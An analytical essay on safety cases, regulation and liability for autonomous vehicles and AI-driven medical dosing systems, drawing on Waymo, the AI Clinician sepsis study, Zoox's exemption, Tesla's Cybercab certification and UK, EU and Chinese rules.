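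Waymo has published the method behind its safety case, but not the complete case. The case's top claim is that the service has no unreasonable risk. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the company divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the car, behavioural hazards from how it drives, and in-service hazards from running the fleet and from the fleet's interactions with the outside world. The in-service layer is a useful addition to an analysis of a single car, because a developer who examines it should find problems such as a shortage of remote staff or a blocked fire station.

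Waymo also has a procedure, the Case Credibility Assessment, for checking whether its arguments are reasonable and its evidence trustworthy. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes it as part of a cycle in which the company predicts that the service will be acceptably safe, then builds confidence as results come in. How well such a cycle works depends on the company's willingness to act on bad results.

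### The AI Clinician's unsafe doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the sepsis software. Doctors don't agree on the right dose, so the team asked experts which decisions would be plainly dangerous. They settled on four scenarios (the University of York's project summary mentions five) and looked for them in 984,269 intensive care records of patients' conditions and treatment. The table gives blood pressure as the average over each heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury.

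| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Times it arose | Times doctors made the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Little or no fluid, and no blood-pressure drug | Pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. The maximum dose of blood-pressure drug | Pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid | Pressure of 55 or less, and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. The maximum dose of fluid | Pressure of 75 or more, and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

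The original AI Clinician chose the unsafe decision less often than doctors in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which was rare, the difference could have been due to chance.

The team then added a penalty to the software's training score, which had depended only on survival. The software now lost 30 points whenever the records showed one of the four unsafe decisions. The team found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was large enough to change the software's choices. After retraining, the software recommended low doses of blood-pressure drugs more often, probably because it had learned not to leave low blood pressure untreated.

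| Who chose the dose | Unsafe decisions | Share of all records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained software made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than doctors and about 6% fewer than its earlier version. This shows that developers can turn a clinical rule into a training signal, but the improvement is modest. The software still recommended something that experts had labelled dangerous in about one record in 52. One likely reason is that it sorts patients into groups and recommends the same dose to everyone in a group. A patient with very low blood pressure may share a group with others who don't need the drug.

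Festor and colleagues also report that the retraining barely reduced the software's expected benefit to patients. They estimate the value of the original policy at 99.5 points, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors' at 0. They expected some fall, because the new score includes the penalties. But if survival adds 100 points and death subtracts 100, as in the 2018 version, a value of 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived, which no choice of fluid and drug doses could plausibly achieve in sepsis. The estimates also have the weaknesses of all judgements from past records, so they are poor evidence that making the software safer did not reduce its benefit.

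The table also doesn't show that doctors made 21,489 mistakes. In scenario A, doctors tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, perhaps deliberately. Doctors had probably also stopped active treatment for some patients who were dying. In scenario B, patients with a certain type of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high pressure.

Exceptions like these are manageable while a doctor reviews each suggestion. At Festor level 4, the developer would have to choose between a penalty, which leaves thousands of dangerous recommendations, and an absolute ban, which would sometimes block the right treatment.

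The team acknowledges that its four scenarios omit many hazards, such as giving extra fluid to someone with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Developers can add more rules, but rules catch only dangers that somebody has already identified.

### Taking the person out of the argument

Intravenous medication in intensive care is a good place to look for undocumented dangers, because nurses prevent many of them in their ordinary work. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* considers what assurance patients, staff and regulators need, and how well existing methods can provide it. The researchers examined clinical scenarios under current practice, with automated equipment and with autonomous equipment, and applied three kinds of hazard analysis.

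Comparing the levels is the most useful part of this design. In current practice, a nurse who replaces an empty syringe also sees the patient's face, the drip and the label on the drug. An automated pump may take over the calculation and leave those checks in place. An autonomous pump that also changes its own syringe would remove them, even if every part of it worked. An analysis that began with the finished pump could easily miss this. These analyses can identify what might go wrong, but they can't measure how often it will.

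To adapt a safety case from Festor level 3 to level 4, the same comparison shows that developers need to find and replace every claim that depends on a person's response.

| Claim at Festor level 3 | Possible replacement | Evidence it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wearer takes sugar when the alarm sounds | The pump cuts insulin early enough to keep glucose above 54 mg/dL without sugar | Supervised nights on which nobody responds until glucose reaches a safety cut-off |
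| A nurse notices that a glucose reading looks wrong | A different type of sensor disagrees, and the pump changes to a cautious preset rate | Tests with sensor errors that look believable |
| The person at the wheel takes over at the edge of the operating domain | The car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | Tests throughout the domain, including roads with no shoulder |
| The person at the wheel moves the car for an ambulance | Remote staff clear the lane within a stated time | Response times in the worst foreseeable hour |

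If the argument for the last replacement depends on remote staff answering in time to prevent harm, those staff are a human backup for that task, even though nobody is in the car. To qualify as Festor level 4, the safety case would have to show that the car gets out of the way by itself or that a slow answer does no harm.

A good record at Festor level 3 gives limited support to the new argument. Suppose a pump causes 2 serious injuries per million hours while people catch 90% of its dangerous errors. Without those people, the same pump would cause 20. Developers therefore need to record every intervention at level 3, including the small ones that nobody would normally report.

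Some claims have no good replacement. A controller that measures only blood pressure, for example, can't recognise a haemorrhage the way an anaesthetist can. The developer can add sensors or exclude patients who might bleed. If neither is practical, the pump needs to stay at Festor level 3.

### Criticisms of safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this encourages confirmation bias, because the writers look for evidence that the system is safe and neglect evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which engineers completed in 2005. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified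 the fire risk, but the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years.

A company with millions of good miles could easily make the same assumption. Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge, but that helps only if somebody has the job of challenging it. SACE calls for an independent reviewer of the design, who may need to come from another organisation if the system is high-risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also favour writing down reasons why a claim might be false, so that the developers have to answer each one.

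It is also hard to know how much confidence a finished case deserves. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and engineers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. This estimate could be too pessimistic, because another safeguard may prevent harm when one claim is false, or too optimistic, if several claims share a mistake. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence and showed that these methods can give implausible results. SACE instead marks where developers must explain in words why they trust an important item, such as the list of hazards. That seems more honest than a doubtful percentage, but it makes cases hard to compare.

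The list of hazards is probably the weakest part of a safety case, because a case can deal thoroughly with every hazard on the list and still omit one that kills somebody. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every situation on a city street. They recommend checking the list against records from systems in service and designing for conditions that nobody predicted. The prompts in UL 4600 also help. Sharing incidents between companies would probably help more, since each company could then list hazards that another had encountered but hadn't expected.

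A developer checks that it conforms to UL 4600 through its own audit and an independent assessor, who may be one of its employees. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the developer gets no special certificate and need not announce the result. Koopman, who helped to write the standard, said that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". He encourages companies to use an outside assessor.

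Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full safety case would reveal their designs and perhaps help attackers. But they could publish their main claims, assumptions and known gaps without the source code. For example, the number of cars that one remote assistant can safely support is an assumption about public safety, and there seems to be little reason to keep it confidential.

A more basic objection is that methods like AMLAS require developers to justify confidence in something they don't understand well enough. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on simple guards and treat the AI as untrusted. Paterson and colleagues note that Bloomfield and others have produced argument templates for this arrangement, with a separate safety monitor.

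Guards work less well for sepsis than for a pump, where the guard is a hard limit on the dose. The four unsafe scenarios could serve as guards, but two of them rely on the pressure in a large vein to judge how much fluid a patient has. Festor and colleagues call that measurement a poor proxy and used it because the records held nothing better. The guards would also stop only clearly dangerous doses, so the safety case would still need evidence that the AI's ordinary doses are good. Developers should use guards wherever a simple one can prevent the harm, but they will still need something like AMLAS for the rest.

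### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings at the time of writing, but both change over time. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it is running, so that the system can switch to a backup if performance drops. Offline monitoring looks for changes that could make the original requirements wrong.

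One example comes from software that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found a hazard that the designers had not listed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded this as a success, so the team had to revise the hazard analysis.

In practice, developers can attach a measurement and a limit to each important assumption. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators.

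| Assumption | What to measure | When to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote staff answer within 10 seconds | Waiting time, minute by minute | The queue starts to grow faster than staff can clear it |
| The car recognises closed lanes | Every entry into a closed lane, with or without a crash | After the first entry that the developers can't explain |
| Glucose sensors rarely read low | Differences from fingerstick tests, by production line | One line differs from the others |
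| The preset insulin rate suits the wearer | The average automatic dose | It drifts well away from the preset rate |

These limits are examples, but developers should set their own before release. A company that waits until after an incident will be tempted to choose a limit that lets it carry on.

Waymo (2025) describes a similar sequence for its own service. The company uses readiness criteria to predict safety before a launch, then checks the prediction against data from the road. Its crash record supports the prediction for injuries on surface streets, but the freeway closures count against it because the problem came back after software updates. When Waymo took its cars off the freeways in November 2026, it in effect withdrew one claim from its safety case and kept the rest.

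After each software update, developers have to check whether the safety case still holds. If they have recorded which evidence supports which claim, they can identify the claims the update affects and repeat only the tests that support them. Without that record, they have to repeat every test or guess which ones to repeat. Machine learning makes the affected claims harder to identify, because retraining a detector to recognise construction cones could also change how it responds to cyclists.

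A robotaxi company can withdraw a safety claim much more easily than an insulin pump maker can. Waymo can keep every car off the freeway within hours. If a pump maker discovers a dangerous assumption at midnight, thousands of its users may be asleep, and it can't simply switch off their insulin. Its safety case therefore needs a plan, written before release, for what the pumps will do when the company learns that part of the case is wrong.

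## Who decides that it is safe enough

Even with a good recall plan, a drug pump will sometimes do harm, and somebody has to decide whether that harm is acceptable. Engineers can estimate the harm, but they can't measure how much of it people should accept. Laws for cars and drugs set the limit in different ways, so a system can pass one threshold and fail another.

### Five thresholds

Suppose human drivers in one region would kill 100 people a year, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. A driverless fleet takes over all that driving and kills 50 people a year, 20 in vehicles and 30 on foot. It has halved total deaths but raised pedestrian deaths by half.

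| Threshold | Does the fleet pass? |
| --- | --- |
| No worse than the average human driver | Yes, 50 deaths against 100 |
| No worse than a careful and competent driver | Only if careful drivers would kill at least 50 people, and probably not for pedestrians alone |
| Lower total harm | Yes, unless cheap rides more than double the amount of driving |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | No, if an affordable change would save more pedestrians |
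| Benefit outweighs risk for the person exposed | Yes for passengers, no for pedestrians |

Being safer than the average driver means something different in each country. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the death rate at about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. A fleet with one death per 100 million miles would be safer than the average American driver but nearly twice as deadly as the average British one.

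The average can also make the driving software look safer than it is. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking that most older cars lack. The software could still be worse than a person driving the same car. They call this a "risk subsidy". The insulin trial by Kudva and colleagues avoided this problem because both groups had glucose sensors.

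A careful and competent driver is sober, awake and not reckless. If drivers who fall short of that cause 40 of the 100 deaths, careful drivers would kill 60 people and the fleet passes, but if they cause 60, careful drivers would kill 40 and the fleet fails. This threshold is hard to apply to statistics because nobody knows how many miles careful people drive. It works better for judging a single decision, for example by asking whether a careful driver would have driven into the smoke in Las Vegas.

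British safety law has long required employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it prevents. If better night-time sensors would cost the fleet £10 million a year and save 10 pedestrians a year, the cost per life saved is £1 million. The British government values preventing a road death at more than twice that, so the company would have to fit the sensors even though it has already halved deaths.

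Medicine usually weighs benefit and risk for the same person. The FDA cleared the iLet insulin pump in 2023 because average glucose had improved, although its trial had recorded more episodes of severe low blood sugar, possibly by chance. The wearer gets the benefit and bears the risk, and can decline the pump. If a device helps adults and harms children, a regulator can approve it for adults only. With driverless cars, any extra risk also falls on pedestrians, who don't get a ride in exchange and aren't asked to consent.

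### Should one number decide?

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think a fleet should have to meet several criteria. It should do less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, without shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, driving negligently or ignoring the industry's own safety standards. It should also have to satisfy regulators about specific dangerous features and address ethical and equity concerns.

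One of their examples is a fleet that halves deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. Hardly anyone would call that safe enough. They also point out that courts don't offset a crash against a good record. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is still at fault for the crash, even after 40 years with a perfect record.

Their strongest argument is practical: when a company first asks to launch, nobody can know its net effect on deaths.

 

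The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 for allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers. In some of their scenarios, this saved hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades than waiting for nearly perfect cars. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, makes the case more bluntly, blaming lawyers who profit from crashes for keeping safer cars off the road.

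If only lives are counted, the reply is right about the imaginary fleet. Waiting a year to fix the pedestrian problem would mean 50 more deaths, with no benefit if the company would have made the same fix with its cars running. But a company that already has permission may make the fix more slowly. A regulator could also keep the cars off the streets where most of the pedestrians die until the fix is ready, which would preserve much of the fleet's benefit.

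The reply also depends on knowing that the fleet halves deaths. Waymo's record on surface streets suggests that delay would lead to more injuries, but there is little evidence of such a benefit for a company with a hundred cars and no published mileage.

The public may want driverless cars to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey study by Liu and colleagues, in which people found driverless cars tolerable if they were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is equivalent to being between five and six times as safe.

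American law applies several of these thresholds to different decisions. An exemption from equipment rules depends on whether the car is as safe overall as one that complies. A recall depends on whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and a negligence claim depends on what a reasonable driver would have done. Waymo had to recall its software over how it handled closed freeway lanes, despite the company's good injury record, because recall law does not let a company offset a defect against lives saved elsewhere.

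### The Zoox exemption

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and many of them assume a driver. Zoox's 2025 letter allowed only unpaid demonstrations, so the company also applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA (2026) granted it from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 cars a year without meeting parts of eight standards: windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection.

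To grant Zoox an exemption, the agency had to find that obeying the standards would prevent the company from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. It also had to find the exemption consistent with the public interest, according to *Zoox* (2026), NHTSA's March notice inviting comments.

Much of that finding concerns equipment. A defroster helps a driver see, so a car without a driver loses little by not having one. This doesn't show whether the software will brake for a child. NHTSA did consider the application's description of the driving system's abilities and asked for more detail, but it had no federal driving standard to judge the answers against. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and need no such exemption, however well or badly their software drives. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions both the exemption and the heavy-smoke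 recall, which are compatible only because they concern different aspects of safety.

NHTSA dealt with the uncertainty by attaching operating authorisations, which it can widen as the technology matures or tighten if something goes wrong. According to Baker Donelson, the terms include bans on driving in bad weather and on carrying unaccompanied children under eight. They also require Zoox to disclose major software and hardware releases and to report disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations every month.

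The agency can also suspend or revoke the authorisation, and it can order every car to stop operating if it identifies an imminent danger. Such an order needs to let each car finish its trip or pull over first, because stopping the cars where they are would repeat the Wuhan outage.

This is a sensible way to permit something that nobody can yet prove safe, provided NHTSA uses the data. Driving under the exemption is unlikely to settle the question of deaths. If Zoox built all 5,000 cars at a steady pace and each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 180 million miles before the exemption expired, short of the 250 million needed even if there were no deaths.

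### Tesla certifies its own car

Tesla did not apply for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks afterwards. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026, and told the agency that the cars met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, to find out how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

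A week later NHTSA issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It replied, but the public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

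The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control for the service brakes, but the Cybercab has no pedal. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did, removing them could break the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules for human drivers don't apply to a car without one. There is some sense in that, and NHTSA says a gear display serves no safety need in such a car. But the agency is adding exceptions to the standards, which driverless cars wouldn't need if they were already exempt, and Zoox thought it needed an exemption from the brake standard. Tesla's position therefore looks weak, though its reasoning is secret.

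The inquiry won't show whether the Cybercab drives well, because Tesla could lose over a missing pedal even if its driving system is excellent, or win even if the system is poor.

### American rules still in draft

Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA had started eight rule changes over the previous year, and that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. The main changes had reached these stages by late October:

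| Subject | Stage |
| --- | --- |
| Gear display, defrosting and wipers | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Tyre and load labels | Proposed in April |
| Hand and foot brake controls | Proposed in June |
| Lighting | Proposed in October |
| Dashboard controls, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels | Planned |

The brake change was a proposal, as Vimal (2026) reports in *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*, although Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, describes it as already decided. None of these changes appears to have become final by early December. If they become final, a company like Zoox may no longer need an exemption, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The conditions attached to an exemption would then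 no longer apply to it either, unless NHTSA or Congress replaces them.

A federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive is much further away, and none exists as of December 2026. The federal Unified Agenda lists it at the "prerule" stage, with an advance notice planned for October 2026 that would ask the public how to test specific driving skills with objective, repeatable methods. NHTSA would then have to write a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. It is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standard, which will outlast the Zoox exemption.

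States fill part of the gap. California requires one permit to drive without a person on board and another to carry paying passengers, and it also barred Waymo from the freeways. A draft bill in Congress would require makers of driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles to write a safety case showing that their vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. Baker Donelson describes the congressional efforts as stalled for now.

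### Britain, Europe and China

Other countries check more before a car goes into service.

| Place | Who gives permission | Who looks after a car with no driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No federal approval of driving, though states may require permits | The company, under any exemption or permit conditions |
| Great Britain | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | A licensed operator |
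| European Union | A national authority approves the vehicle type | The manufacturer and the transport operator |
| China | City governments, under national rules | The company, with remote safety staff |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires its safety principles to aim both for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads that are safer overall than they would otherwise be. The imaginary fleet would meet the second aim but might fail the first.

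The Act also distinguishes cars by whether anyone on board is responsible. A "user in charge" sits where they can take control and must respond if the car signals them to take over. On a "no user in charge" journey, everyone inside is a passenger, and a licensed operator must oversee the trip and deal with problems. This distinction is closer to the Festor scale than to the SAE levels because it depends on whether a responsible person is present. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for earlier trials of passenger services.

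The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. As first adopted, they allowed up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. They require a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use, and suggest a rough target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, somewhat below the rate for British drivers and less than a third of the American rate. A small fleet could not drive enough miles to show that it meets this target, so an approval authority has to rely largely on engineering evidence.

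UN rules influence many of these laws. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane while a person stands ready to take over. It treats a crash as avoidable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a much broader draft for automated driving, which requires a safety case and monitoring once vehicles are in service. The vote by its parent body was set for June. The EU, Britain and Japan recognise approvals under a UN agreement that neither the United States nor China has joined.

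China regulates the remote staff directly. Trial guidelines from its transport ministry in December 2023 let fully automated taxis operate without staff on board in city-approved areas, with at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty. China's ratio would have kept the queue short in San Francisco, but would have helped little in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection.

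The draft national standard completed in June addresses that failure more directly, because it would require cars to cope without a connection. But Baidu had not explained the outage by early September, so it is hard to judge whether the draft covers what went wrong.

### Permission to dose

The FDA, unlike NHTSA, reviews most devices of this kind before anyone can sell them. A device similar to one already on the market must be as safe and effective as that device. For a new type of device with moderate risk, the probable benefits must outweigh the probable risks. The highest-risk devices need more extensive evidence.

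The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is only advice, but insulin systems also have binding requirements. In 2019 the agency created a category for software that calculates insulin doses and works with separate pumps and sensors. Developers must supply clinical data on the people who will use the software and show that treatment stays safe when the connection between the parts is lost and restored.

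The glucose sensor must meet numerical limits on accuracy. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for example, the developer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% fall within 15 mg/dL of a blood test, and none of those readings in the clinical study may come from a person whose blood glucose is actually above 180 mg/dL. No American rule sets a comparable figure for how reliably a driverless car must recognise smoke or a closed lane. But a clinical study tests the sensors that the maker supplies, so it cannot reveal a fault that later develops on one production line, as happened at Abbott.

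Software updates are a harder problem because a new version may not behave like the one the FDA reviewed. Since 2022, US law has let a company get approval in advance for a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes, how the company will test each one, and what results it needs before release. A pump maker might plan to retrain its meal detection and release the new version only if it causes no more episodes of low blood sugar than the old one on a fixed set of recorded nights. Extending the pump's use to young children would normally need a new review.

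This is better than the arrangement for cars, where a company can change a whole fleet's driving software and the regulator mostly learns about bad updates from recalls. Zoox's duty to disclose major releases is a small step in the same direction.

Europe puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class if their diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, while the FDA puts insulin controllers in its middle class. European law also requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which combines two of the five thresholds. Despite the higher European classification, CamAPS Liberty reached users in Europe before any comparable system reached Americans.

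### Can software prescribe?

An insulin pump changes doses without being a prescriber, because its software works within a clinician's prescription for the insulin and the pump. Software that chooses a drug or renews a prescription by itself is different, because US federal law requires a state-licensed practitioner to do the prescribing.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill's introduction suggests that software does not already qualify. Utah's renewal pilot with Doctronic depends on the state waiving some of its rules for a trial, so it sets no precedent for other states. ARPA-H's planned heart agents would need the FDA to agree that the software is safe and state law to settle who is prescribing.

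A 2016 law also excludes some programs that advise clinicians from device regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. This exemption is reasonable only if clinicians do review it, but the doctors in the Imperial simulation paid no extra attention to the explanations when a dose was unsafe.

### Who answers for the harm

Koopman and Widen imagine a car whose maker invites the driver to take a nap. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the sleeping driver. Koopman and Widen say the law on such cases is unsettled. They propose treating the computer like a human driver and holding the manufacturer responsible for the computer's negligence.

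Product liability already lets victims sue a manufacturer, but they usually have to prove that the product was defective. For a dented door or a broken wrist, hiring experts to examine driving software could cost more than the claim is worth. Showing that the car ran a red light is much simpler. A revised EU directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

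Britain settles more of this in advance. A user in charge is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever is at fault. Police in California could not ticket a car with no driver, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of the violation.

Responsibility for a drug pump may fall on the manufacturer for defects, the hospital for maintenance and staffing, and the clinician for choosing the patient and the settings. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many lawsuits under state law. Devices that the FDA clears as similar to existing ones mostly lack that protection, so the makers of many insulin systems can still face such suits.

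The person nearest to an accident often gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

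The driver in that case had a wheel, a brake and a duty to watch. Without a driver or clinician, the person closest to the failure might be a remote assistant who approved a bad path, or a pump wearer who slept through an alarm. They are easy to blame because their mistakes are easy to describe, while the decision to give one assistant 43 cars is made over many meetings.

A fairer inquiry would start with whether the person could have prevented the harm. For the assistant, this means checking what the screen showed, how many other cars were waiting, and how many seconds were left. If the insulin had already made the wearer unconscious when the alarm sounded, the manual's instruction to respond to alarms should not make them responsible.
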